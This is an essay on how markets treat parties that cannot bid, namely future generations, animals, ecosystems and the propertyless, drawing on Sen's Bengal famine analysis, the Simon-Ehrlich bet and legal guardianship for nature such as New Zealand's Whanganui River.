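# Parties without a market voice: future people, animals, ecosystems and people with nothing to trade

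## What it takes to be heard in a market

A market allocates goods through the offers people make to one another. Someone who wants bread, land or a day's work offers money for it, and the seller accepts or refuses. Many such dealings together determine prices, what an economy produces and who receives it. The results also affect those who can offer little or nothing. People born a century from now will live with whatever mines and forests present owners leave behind. The price of meat shapes how farmers keep their animals. A labourer with no land and no work needs food as much as anyone but, with little money to offer, can do little to get the local shop to stock it.

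Market voice is the ability to affect prices and production by buying, selling or withholding something one owns. An unrepresented party is a being or group that is affected by market outcomes but has no market voice of its own. Economists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much help such parties need. Some argue that owners, heirs and buyers already look after them. Others argue that only trustees with legal powers can do so, or that any voice in a market ultimately depends on power.

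### Bids and what stands behind them

The classic account of what prices do is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge a society needs to use its resources well is never all held in one place. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and an estate agent knows of a passing opportunity. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply fails. Tin becomes more expensive, and its users economise on it without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads through industries whose managers have never heard of the original event.

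An offer starts this process. Someone gives up more than before to get tin, or an owner of tin holds out for more. A want doesn't change the price, however urgent it is, unless someone backs it with an offer. Economists therefore distinguish wants in general from effective demand, which is wants backed by the money to pay for them. That money has to come from a person's endowment, meaning what they own before trading, including their capacity to work.

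An endowment also allows a person to refuse a deal. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) compares making agreements with voting: a citizen has a small voice in a very large decision, while a person who takes a job or buys a house has a large voice in a small one. By this argument, people have a fair say only if they have a real opportunity to refuse. Someone with few resources has little to fall back on if a deal fails, and so has more at stake and less power over the terms.

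### Ten loaves

Suppose a baker auctions ten loaves, one at a time, and there is no other bread in town. One bidder is rich and would pay up to five coins for each loaf to serve her guests. The other is starving and has only three coins. He bids all three for the first loaf, she bids four, and he drops out. The other nine sales go the same way, so she gets all the bread and he gets none.

This result is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. She values a loaf at five coins and he can pay at most three, so no trade remains that both would accept. If he had owned the ten loaves at the start, he would have eaten some and perhaps sold her the rest, and that result would also have been Pareto efficient. The two outcomes differ because the endowments differ, and efficiency gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

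The example also shows that willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for something, is a weak measure of need because it depends on how much the person has. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses in money, commonly relies on it. A party has standing in such an analysis when the analyst counts its gains and losses. Even if both bidders had standing, the analyst would still value the hungry bidder's need at three coins.

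The man's three coins still had some effect, because his bid pushed the price up from, say, one coin to four. If an extra loaf costs two coins to bake, the baker has a reason to bake more tomorrow, and the man may get one of the new loaves once the rich buyer has enough for her guests. If an extra loaf costs four coins to bake, he will not get one. A man with no coins would have affected neither the price nor the baking.

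Starvation can persist in a whole economy even when its markets are efficient. Textbook proofs that competitive markets are efficient usually assume that everyone could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped that assumption and found that the efficiency result still held. Their main example is a farming economy in which some people own land and others can offer only their labour. In an invented example of such an economy, a hundred farmers each need one sack of grain to live and can each do two units of work. Growing a sack takes one unit of work and one unit of land. Sixty farmers own 150 units of land in equal shares, and the other forty own none.

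The land can yield 150 sacks, one and a half times what everyone needs. But the hundred farmers have 200 units of work to offer, and the land can employ only 150. Competition for work pushes the wage down until two units of work buy one sack. Seventy-five farmers work and live, including all the landowners, who end up with 2.25 sacks each. The other 25, all landless, starve. The outcome is Pareto efficient because the land is already yielding all it can, so any grain for them would have to come out of somebody else's share.

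Coles and Hammond wrote partly to show that people can starve even when the price mechanism is working. In their example, redistributing land or paying everyone out of an income tax keeps the whole population alive whenever that is physically possible, but a food subsidy saves no one.

### Sen's entitlement account

Coles and Hammond built on the work of the economist Amartya Sen. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) argued that starvation means that some people do not have enough to eat, which can happen whether or not there is enough food for everyone. What people can eat depends on what they own and what they can exchange it for. A person's "exchange entitlement" is Sen's term for all the combinations of goods they could obtain by trading what they own or using it to produce something. State benefits expand this range and taxes reduce it. If none of these combinations includes enough food,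 the person must starve unless they receive charity or steal.

On this account there are two routes to starvation. People can lose part of their endowment, as when a family sells its land or its cattle die. Or they can keep everything they own and find that it buys less. For somebody who lives by selling one thing, Sen wrote the most food that the person can command as

F = q × (p / p_food),

where q is the quantity sold, p its price and p_food the price of food. A barber goes hungry if customers stop coming, which lowers q, or if rice becomes dear relative to haircuts, which lowers the ratio of prices. Neither event requires a bad harvest.

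The formula also explains why people who are equally poor can face very different risks. A sharecropper farms another person's land and receives part of the crop, while a labourer on a fixed wage receives money. A review of Sen's book in the London Review of Books pointed out that the labourer is in some ways safer while food prices are stable, because the sharecropper bears the risk of a poor crop. When food prices rise sharply, the sharecropper is better off.

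### Bengal, 1943

Sen's main case was the famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the deaths at about 1.5 million. Sen corrected for unregistered deaths, counted the epidemics that continued until 1946, and arrived at around 3 million. Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* gives two to three million.

In Calcutta the wholesale price of rice rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Wages in the countryside did not follow. From the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district, Sen reconstructed what an unskilled man's daily wage would buy, setting December 1941 at 100:

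| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

These records come from one locality, but the Commission's cruder figures show the same trend across the whole province. By 1943 a farm wage bought about a third of the grain it had bought in 1939–40. Other trades fared no better. In the market town of Bolpur, the price of a haircut in the summer of 1943 bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941.

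Destitution broadly followed the pattern that the entitlement account predicts. According to a survey of 386 villages, 9.6 percent of fishing families and 4.6 percent of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, against 1.3 percent of peasant cultivators and sharecroppers. In Calcutta, official and employers' schemes protected industrial and government workers by guaranteeing food to more than a million of them and their dependants.

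Sen attributed the price rises in the Bengal famine of 1943 first to war spending. The government was paying for military construction largely by printing money, and the people who earned that money bid up the price of rice for everyone else. Speculation and panic hoarding then drove the price higher. He estimated that the grain supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. People died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was guarding. He wrote that market demands "are not reflections of biological needs or psychological desires"; they depend on what people have to exchange.

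Historians and economists have disputed the supply figures ever since. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda concluded in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010) that the shortfall was real, though nobody can now establish its size. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the winter crop, and the Japanese occupation of Burma had cut off imports. Even a normal harvest barely fed the province. One minister's estimate in February 1943 implied that the crop fell 2.4 million tons short of the province's needs, while a leading merchant put the shortage at one million.

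Ó Gráda also found little trace of the hoards that Sen's explanation requires. In August 1943 the authorities sent 2,850 officers to inspect 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah, and they found almost no hoards. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 concerned rice. Prices also did not fall as far after the next harvest as they should have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks. Ó Gráda mainly blamed the war cabinet in London, which declined to divert enough shipping to import grain.

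In *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (2020), the agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick accuses Sen of systematically misrepresenting the evidence and warns that a mistaken theory of famine can cause deaths. His *The Bengal Famine* describes how the provincial government blamed speculators for the high prices and released grain in Calcutta to frighten them into selling.

Ó Gráda's evidence seriously weakens the claim that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders kept it off the market, but it weakens the entitlement account much less. Sen accepted that a shortage can cause starvation, by raising the price of food beyond what some people can pay. Ó Gráda's comparison of 24 districts lends this some support. The size of the fall in farm output did not help explain where deaths rose most. Harvests fell less in the east of the province than in the west, but the eastern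 districts normally depended on rice from elsewhere, and they suffered more. Whatever the true size of the crop, the loss fell most heavily on people whose earnings could no longer buy rice.

### Four ways to lack a market voice

Bengal's labourers had a market voice and lost most of it within months. Other parties never had one, and the reasons differ.

People not yet born have no voice in a market because they own nothing and can't bid for a barrel of oil or pay its owner to leave it in the ground. An owner may still consider their wants, since oil left in the ground can be sold later to them or their contemporaries. But investors scale future gains and losses down to a present value, using a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 5 percent a year, a hundred coins due in fifty years count for about nine today.

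Animals and ecosystems exist now but cannot trade, because they cannot hold money or refuse a sale. Small children are in a similar position. In *Noxious Markets*, the philosopher Debra Satz uses child labour to show the danger of parents making a bargain when nobody can be certain that the child gains from it. Anyone who acts for such a party is either a proxy or a guardian. A proxy is a market participant whose own interest or affection leads them to act for an unrepresented party, such as a shopper who pays more for eggs out of concern for hens. A guardian is a person or body with legal authority to act for a party that cannot act for itself. When somebody pays to protect a forest, additionality is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the payment. If the owner never meant to fell the trees, the payment made no difference to the forest.

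People without property are free to trade, but they may have nothing that others want. The landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model had only their labor, and there was more of it than the land could use. Historians dispute whether the enclosure of common land created such a workforce in England. A population's exposure to this risk depends partly on how its income is split between the labor share, the fraction paid for work, and the capital share, the fraction paid to owners of assets. People who own no assets live on the labor share or on transfers. In the extreme case of full automation, machines could do all economically valuable work without people, and the capacity to work might no longer earn people enough to live on.

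Some people own things that others want, but nobody enforces their rights, so others can take those things instead of bidding for them. Sen's account mostly leaves out such cases because it deals with what people can obtain legally, but he recorded one from Szechwan, China, in 1925. Retreating soldiers carried off a district's grain on every pack animal they could find. The troops who replaced them took the remaining food, and the inhabitants starved.

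## The view that owners, heirs and buyers speak for those who cannot trade

Those who can't bid in a market may still benefit from the bids of others. A landowner who hopes to sell one day has to think about what later buyers will want. Parents save for their children and grandchildren out of what economists call dynastic altruism, and some shoppers care how farmers treat their animals. Defenders of markets argue that such proxies look after the unrepresented better than officials do, because owners lose their own money when they neglect what they own. In *Eco-Socialism*, Fred Smith (2010) conceded that trees cannot act in court but wrote that "behind every tree can stand an owner".

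### What a young forest is worth today

The argument starts from what economists call capitalization. Buyers decide what to pay for a lasting asset, such as land, a mine or a company, based on the income they expect from it and what they expect the next buyer to pay.

Suppose a landowner aged 80 is thinking of planting a forest that will be worth $1,000,000 when the trees mature in 60 years. She won't live to fell them. But at a discount rate of 4 percent, the forest's value today is

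1,000,000 / 1.04^60 ≈ $95,000.

If planting costs her $40,000, she can plant the trees, sell the young forest and spend the profit on herself. The buyer need not live to see the harvest either, because the forest will be worth about $208,000 after twenty years and $456,000 after forty. Each owner can sell at a gain, and an owner who lets the trees die loses money at once. None of them has to care about people living 60 years from now, as long as they expect somebody to pay for the timber.

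The economist Richard Stroup argues in *Environmentalism, Free-Market* that future damage to land makes its owner poorer as soon as an appraiser or potential buyer can foresee it, even if the damage is decades away. For oil and ore, the same reasoning leads to Hotelling's rule, under which the value of a deposit left in the ground should rise at the rate of interest.

Discounting also limits how far ahead an owner has reason to look. At 4 percent, $1,000,000 is worth about $19,800 today if it is due in 100 years, about $390 if due in 200, and less than a cent if due in 500. Even at 2 percent, the 500-year sum is worth only about $50, which gives an owner little reason to invest. Resale doesn't extend the owner's horizon, because each buyer bases their price only on what the next buyer will pay.

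In *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations*, the philosopher Clark Wolf (1996) imagined two farmers who can either work their land sustainably or take higher yields for ninety years, after which the land produces almost nothing. Each year's trades could be Pareto efficient throughout. At a 4 percent discount rate, everything that sustainable land would yield after year ninety makes up only about 3 percent of its present value, so an owner could come out ahead by ruining the land for good in return for yields 4 percent higher until then. A defender of markets might answer that if many owners did this, the remaining good land would become very valuable, giving others a reason to preserve theirs. That holds as long as people at that time could afford to pay for the land.

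### Owners as brokers

Capitalization works only where somebody owns the asset. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), Harold Demsetz described communal ownership, under which everyone in a community may hunt, till or mine the land and nobody can keep others out. A hunter who spares an animal leaves it for the next hunter, so they all take too much too soon. They could agree to hold back, but negotiating and policing the agreement would be expensive, and future generations could not take part. Those generations might be glad to pay present hunters to stop, Demsetz wrote, but "they have no living agent to place their claims on the market". Nobody alive would gain by paying in their place, because anyone could then hunt the animals saved. Demsetz compared a private owner to a broker, whose wealth depends on how well he weighs present claims against future ones.

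His main evidence came from anthropologists' work on the Indigenous hunters of Quebec and Labrador. Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s describe no private hunting land. Families hunted mainly for food and the few furs they needed, so one family's hunting did little harm to others. Then European traders began buying furs, which made each animal more valuable and hunting more intense. By the early eighteenth century, hunters around Quebec were marking territories by cutting their crests into trees. The oldest and most complete territories lay near the first centres of the fur trade.

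In Labrador, some families divided their land into quarters, hunted in a different one each year, and kept a tract in the middle as a reserve for shortages. Hunters on the southwestern plains developed nothing similar. The animals there had little commercial value and wandered too far to fence in. Demsetz concluded that people create property rights when the gains outweigh the cost of enforcing them. The early rules around Quebec also let a starving hunter kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

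Demsetz acknowledged that a rigorous test of his theory would require much more evidence. In his account, communal owners also have no rules limiting what each of them takes. Margaret McKean, who studies shared natural resources, describes many arrangements in which people manage a resource together, including communal pastures alongside privately owned fields. The argument against unrestricted use therefore does not by itself justify individual ownership. The Labrador families also conserved the stock of beavers so that they could keep killing them. An owner's interest in a species can prevent its extinction without improving the lives of individual animals.

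### Free-market environmentalism

Terry Anderson and Donald Leal's book *Free Market Environmentalism* (1991) belongs to a movement that turned this kind of reasoning into a programme. According to Wolf, its advocates want governments to remove barriers to trade and create property rights in things nobody owns, from coral reefs to herds of whales. Stroup says the law must define such rights clearly, and owners must be able to defend them easily and sell them freely. Without the right to sell, an elderly forester could not collect the $95,000.

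Stroup's best example of owners protecting a habitat comes from England and Scotland, where the right to fish a stretch of river is private property. Many owners are small anglers' clubs whose members have modest means. They have won damages from polluters and court orders to stop the pollution, and they have formed an association ready to sue. These cases succeeded well before pollution became a matter of public policy, and the precedents are now strong enough that owners seldom need to go to court. The fish get cleaner water because the owners want to protect their fishing. However, Stroup advocates this approach and gives no figures for how many rivers the clubs have kept clean.

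Stroup contrasts private owners with the city of Seattle. In the early twentieth century a couple named Beck ran Ravenna Park, which had magnificent Douglas firs and thousands of visitors a day. The city feared that a later owner might neglect the park, so it forced the Becks to sell in 1911. The great trees soon began to disappear, and by 1972 the park was ugly and dangerous. Stroup blames officials who had no money of their own at stake.

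One badly run park can't show that owners usually do better than officials. The Becks also had a business reason to keep their trees, which the owner of a remote swamp would not have. Stroup's answer for places like that is the land trust, a private body that holds land to preserve it. A 1980 directory listed 748 land trusts in the United States. Their supporters are proxies who act from affection for a place, so the trusts can protect only as much land as those supporters are willing to fund.

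Much of nature still has no owner. Stroup points out that property rights in cattle seemed impossible to enforce on the Great Plains until ranchers hired mounted cowboys and later put up barbed wire. He hopes that new technology will make property rights enforceable for whales, migratory birds and perhaps the ozone layer.

### Simon's substitutes

In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the opening chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2*, the economist Julian Simon denied that people must eventually use up a mineral however carefully its owners ration it. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond in the four ways that Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy list in Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*: they use less, look for new supplies, recycle, and find or invent substitutes. The discoveries outlast the shortage, so Simon expected the price to end up lower than before.

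Simon's claim that resources are not finite rests on defining them by what they do for people. A telephone company wants to carry calls, and glass fibre can do that as well as copper wire. The supply of "copper" in this sense depends on human inventiveness, to which Simon saw no limit. Substitution can also benefit animals. When ivory became expensive, manufacturers began making billiard balls from Bakelite, an early plastic. According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), this reduced elephant poaching.

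Simon supported the theory with long price records. Since 1800, an hour's work in the United States has bought more and more copper. Farming, mining and energy together fell from nearly half the value of national output in 1890 to 3.7 percent in 1988.

Simon also argued that today's price already reflects future scarcity. Speculators who foresee a shortage buy the material early and store it, which raises its price immediately. In his account, this moves goods from people who want them now to people who will pay more for them later. Sen, however, counted speculative hoarding among the causes of the Bengal famine.

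### The bet

In 1980 Simon publicly challenged people who predicted shortages to bet on their predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* had warned about population growth, accepted with two colleagues. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay him if they cost less.

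All five became cheaper in real terms, although the world's population grew by about a fifth. The basket cost $1,003.93 in 1990, according to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), while inflation over the decade was 57.4 percent. To keep its value, the basket would have had to cost about $1,574. The difference is a real fall of 36 percent, and it roughly matches the $576.07 cheque Ehrlich sent Simon.

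Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, reran the bet over every ten-year stretch from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them, and 59.5 percent of the 25-year stretches. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, considered what each man could have known in 1980 and concluded that, with a carefully chosen set of materials, Ehrlich should win more often than not.

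Pooley and Tupy got a different answer in the Human Progress study by comparing metal prices with the hourly pay of blue-collar workers. On that measure, Simon wins 54.2 percent of the ten-year periods up to 2019, or 69.9 percent if wartime years are left out, as they argue a clause in the original contract requires.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the periods overlap, so a single boom or slump decides many of them at once. The long-run trend is more informative. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), found that the real prices of the five metals are not much different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reports that an index of 42 commodities was lower in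 2024 than in 1980. Ehrlich expected steep increases, and so far Simon's explanation fits the record much better.

How much anyone gains from this depends on their income. Pooley and Tupy calculate that the basket took 87 percent less working time to buy in 2019 than in 1900. That happened because wages rose much faster than metal prices. Someone whose income had not risen with wages would have found metals about as expensive in 2019 as in 1900.

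Metals also have owners, unlike the atmosphere. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. These included rising temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air and fewer species of plants and animals. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. Legal Planet's article, a tribute to Ehrlich by a friend, replies that such things matter greatly to people even though nobody buys or sells them. This is a serious gap in Simon's theory, which relies on rising prices to make people look for substitutes, because a species that nobody owns may have no price to rise when it becomes rare.

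### Richer descendants

If Simon is right, later generations will be better off than people are now. An Independent Institute article about him describes long-run enrichment as a trend that is unlikely to end. Some defenders of markets conclude from this that asking people today to sacrifice for their descendants means taking from the poor to give to the rich.

If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, the average person in a century will be about seven times as rich as today. If an extra dollar also does half as much good for someone with twice the income, a dollar given up now must provide more than seven dollars in a hundred years to do as much good as it would today. A conservation project that returned only five dollars would therefore do more harm than good, but a dollar invested at 4 percent would grow to about fifty. So even if its assumptions are accepted, the argument counts only against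 sacrifices that bring low returns.

It also assumes that growth will continue. If incomes instead fell by 1 percent a year, people a century from now would have little more than a third of what people have today, and saving for them would mean giving to poorer people. Even if average income rises, a wealthy person who saves today may be helping somebody much poorer in the future. Money also can't replace everything. Wolf remarks that it is easier to imagine a substitute for copper than for clean air.

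Wolf also shows that the case for relying on owners makes the same assumption about growth. An owner keeps oil in the ground because she expects later buyers to pay more for it. If she expects them to be poor, she should sell now, however badly they will need the oil, because they, like the hungry man at the bread auction, won't be able to pay much. Owners therefore have less reason to conserve for later generations the poorer they expect those generations to be.

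## The view that trustees and guardians must speak for them

If owners conserve only what later buyers can pay for, somebody else has to look after people who will be unable to pay. The economist Arthur Pigou gave that job to the state in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He thought people see their future pleasures as smaller than present ones merely because they are further away. *Pigou and Future Generations* (Collard, 1996) lists two more of his reasons for expecting each generation to invest too little: people die, and their ties to later generations are weak.

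Resale doesn't correct the error if buyers make it too. Suppose half of the 4 percent discount rate is impatience of this kind. At 2 percent, the forest that will be worth $1,000,000 in 60 years would be worth about $305,000 today instead of $95,000. If planting cost $150,000, people who discount at 4 percent wouldn't plant it, but people who saw the future clearly would. A defender of markets can answer that the same $150,000 invested at 4 percent would leave descendants even more, but the money helps them only if somebody actually saves it.

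Pigou also worried about wasting coal. Fast ships burned enormous quantities of it to take an hour off the passage to New York, and he feared that this might one day prevent a descendant from making the passage at all. He wrote that government is the "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens" and should defend exhaustible resources by law if necessary. But the interests of the two groups can conflict, and only present citizens vote. If voters are as short-sighted as investors, a government that obeys them will be short-sighted too. Pigou's argument shows why the unborn need a trustee, but not why an elected government would be a good one.

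### Stone's proposal

The American lawyer Christopher Stone, in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. He wanted each to have a separate representative with a duty to it alone. People could still fell some trees under his proposal. In his sense, a thing holds rights if someone can bring legal action on its behalf, the court counts injury to the thing itself, and any award is used for its benefit.

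A polluted stream met none of these conditions under the common law. Only a person with rights of their own, typically a landowner downstream, could sue. If pollution cost a hundred such owners $100 each a year, the total damage would be $10,000 a year, but perhaps none of them would find a lawsuit worth the trouble. Some might be polluters themselves, or depend on the polluting factory for work. When somebody did sue, judges weighed the owners' losses against the factory's costs and ignored the harm to fish and turtles. The winner could spend the damages on anything, or accept money to let the pollution continue.

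Stone borrowed his remedy from the law on adults who can no longer manage their affairs. An environmental group or other friend of a stream would ask a court to appoint it as the stream's guardian. The guardian could inspect the water, speak at official hearings and sue in the stream's name. A court could remove a guardian who had a conflict of interest.

The guardian would claim for the harm to the stream as well as to its neighbours. In one of Stone's examples, a factory does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the owners who sue have lost only $3,000. If cleaning up would cost the factory $6,000, it saves money by paying the owners and continuing to pollute. Once it also has to pay for the damage to the stream, cleaning up is cheaper. The stream's share of the money would go into a trust fund to pay for restoring it and for the guardian's fees.

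Pricing the damage is the hardest step. Stone suggested starting with the cost of repair, such as dredging a river and restocking it with fish, but saw that this could be excessive. He imagined a nuclear plant that saves a million homes a dollar each per year and warms the sea enough to kill a rare kind of sea urchin. Preventing the harm would use up the whole saving. As a compromise, the plant could establish a colony of urchins elsewhere. Where no compromise was possible, Stone wanted courts to make a rough estimate, as they do for human pain, and to err on the high side. He acknowledged that such figures express what a society decides to value. A guardian therefore cannot supply the information about value that Hayek found in prices, though a market price for the urchins would not have included their interests either.

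While Stone was writing, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was trying to stop Walt Disney from building a resort in California's Mineral King Valley. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the club lacked standing, the right to bring the case. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, Justice William Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and argued that the valley should be able to sue for its own preservation. The valley did not become a legal person, but Disney never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to a national park in 1978.

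### The Whanganui River

New Zealand came close to carrying out Stone's plan, though its aim was to settle claims over the Whanganui River. The Māori tribes, or iwi, of the river had contested the Crown's control of it for well over a century. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river a legal person named Te Awa Tupua, which comprises the whole river from the mountains to the sea, including what the Act calls its metaphysical elements.

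Two people act in the river's name. The iwi nominate one and a government minister nominates the other, and they appoint both jointly. Both must act in the river's interests, and the Auditor-General audits them. The Whanganui Chronicle (2017) reported that the first two, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, would represent neither the Crown nor the iwi. According to the NZ Herald, they serve three-year terms and administer a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

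The river, as Te Awa Tupua, also came to own most of the riverbed that had belonged to the Crown. Its guardians may not sell the bed but can lease parts of it for less than 35 years. The river now has a small market voice through them, because it can hold money and they can, in some cases, refuse the use of its bed. It did not acquire the water, and anyone who wants to take, dam or divert the water, or discharge into it, needs a permit from the authorities but not the guardians' consent. Existing permits continued, including those of Genesis Energy, an electricity company that diverts water from the headwaters to its power stations.

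The river's status has the most effect when officials draw up plans. In an impact statement, the Ministry of Justice (2016) explained that councils would have to "recognise and provide for" that status when preparing or changing regional and district plans. For other decisions under the main planning law, including permits, they would have the weaker duty to "have particular regard" to it.

*Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) gives the best account of what changed in practice, drawing on more than 30 interviews held between November 2022 and January 2023. A collective of local sub-tribes helps to govern a project to revive the port at the river's mouth, and staff and contractors are trained in the river's values. The project's planners aim to restore abundance, whereas the standard under ordinary planning law is to avoid, remedy or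 mitigate damage. A 17-member group that includes iwi, councils, conservationists and Genesis Energy has also drawn up a strategy for the whole river.

Cribb and colleagues credit Māori law and these new institutions more than legal personhood. The Whanganui tribes' own trust supported their research, which describes how people make decisions, not whether the water is cleaner. Progress has been slow. Te Ao Māori News' *Whanganui River iwi take next steps to restore Te Awa Tupua* (2024) reported that the tribes had only recently settled the strategy, seven years after the Act, and still needed an action plan. The Department of Conservation's *Mouri Tūroa* (2025) describes a four-year project with the trust to reduce erosion and improve water quality. A national jobs programme funded the project, so it might have gone ahead without the river's new status.

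In *The limits of legal personhood*, Hemopereki Simon (2026) objects that the arrangement leaves ultimate control with the state. He argues that the river becomes a legal subject only through state-approved human representatives, and that Māori take part without recovering authority over land and water. The rules on water support his objection, because the guardians have the least power over water, which the river's users want most.

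### Los Cedros and Happy

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature and, instead of appointing guardians, lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce them. The local government of Cotacachi brought a case over Los Cedros, a cloud forest where the state mining company and a Canadian partner held concessions over about two thirds of the protected area. In 2021 the Constitutional Court applied nature's rights to the forest. The judges found that mining there could drive species to extinction, and that the state had to act on that risk without waiting for proof. They cancelled the project's environmental registration and water permits and barred mining in the forest.

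The Los Cedros ruling is stronger evidence for giving ecosystems legal rights than anything from the Whanganui, because the court stopped a specific project that the government wanted. But the forest was already protected, and the judges also relied on people's rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation, so nobody can tell how the case would have ended on those human rights alone.

Animals have fared worse in American courts. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, asked New York's courts to release Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since the 1970s, to a sanctuary. It sought a writ of habeas corpus, an order requiring a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. Its lawyers cited research on elephant intelligence, and Happy had passed a test of recognising herself in a mirror. In 2022 the state's highest court refused by five votes to two. Chief Judge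 Janet DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and warned of the consequences for farming, pet ownership and medical research. Judge Rowan Wilson dissented, writing that courts had used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

The same group lost a similar case over five elephants in Colorado, where the state's supreme court ruled unanimously in January 2025 that the writ does not extend to animals. Legislatures can still protect animals directly, for instance by banning forms of confinement. But such laws leave enforcement to officials and give no one a general right to sue on an animal's behalf.

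### Commissioners for the unborn

Future people can't have a guardian in quite the same way, because nobody yet knows who they will be. Stone's 2010 essay collection, also called *Should trees have standing?*, still discusses the idea of a guardian for future generations. Around that time, two legislatures began or ended experiments of this kind.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from government bodies and comment on bills in most fields other than defence and foreign affairs. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which gave him some power to delay a bill. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006 they did not replace him, and in 2010 they abolished the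 post.

Wales chose a gentler design in a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner advises them, reviews their conduct and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, but the commissioner can't overrule it. The courts haven't been much help either. When opponents of a school closure relied on the law, a High Court judge held that its duties were too general to support their claim.

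Supporters often cite the proposed M4 relief motorway near Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford gave both cost and environmental damage as reasons, so Howe's influence on the decision is uncertain. Her successor, Derek Walker, published a report in April 2025 that urged the Welsh Government to set aside money for preventing problems instead of treating them later, but ministers decide whether to do so. Some governments also count future people's gains and losses in official appraisals, which does not require a commissioner.

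### Who checks the guardian?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a guardian depends on people other than the ward. Ministers and legislators choose commissioners and set their budgets, and advocacy groups need donors. A guardian may lose nothing by misjudging the needs of a river, unlike an owner, who loses money by misjudging what later buyers want.

Defenders reply that the law already accepts this risk for infants. A baby can't instruct a lawyer, yet parents and trustees manage its affairs, and a court can intervene if they neglect or cheat it. Stone thought the needs of natural objects were often easier to judge than those of the companies and governments that lawyers routinely speak for. He could tell from the dry blades and yellow patches on his lawn that it needed water.

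Speaking for a lawn is easy because its owner has already decided that it should be green. A dam destroys habitat for some fish and creates it for others, so a guardian of "the river" has to choose between them. Stone admitted that the larger the natural object, the less certain anyone can be of what it needs. Even with a single animal, Happy, the people claiming to know her interests disagreed. The advocates wanted her moved to a sanctuary, while the zoo maintained that she was well cared for where she was.

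Infants are also better protected than the other wards because they usually have relatives who notice mistreatment, and they can sue a dishonest trustee when they grow up. A river can't check its guardian's accounts, and people born in 2150 can't dismiss a trustee who serves today. Stone called oversight a particularly acute problem for this reason and suggested that the attorney general supervise guardians, as with charities. The final check would then be an official who answers to present voters. Such an official can catch theft or idleness but is much less reliable when protecting the ward would be unpopular.

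A ward's rights are harder to remove when they are in a constitution. The Knesset could end its Commission for Future Generations with an ordinary law, but Ecuador's government cannot delete the rights of nature without changing the constitution. In November 2025 President Daniel Noboa asked voters to approve an assembly that would write a new one. Voters rejected the proposal and the rights of nature stayed in force, though voters had many reasons to reject it besides protecting those rights.

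## The view that a voice in markets depends on power

Some economists and philosophers argue that trade depends on power. On their view, property is a claim that somebody can make others respect, and people who can't secure that respect have nothing to bargain with. A deed gives a landowner a market voice because neighbours, police and courts keep everyone else off the land. If they stopped, nobody would pay her for it. Ecuador's forests depend on other people in much the same way, keeping their constitutional rights only while judges apply them and mining companies obey the judges.

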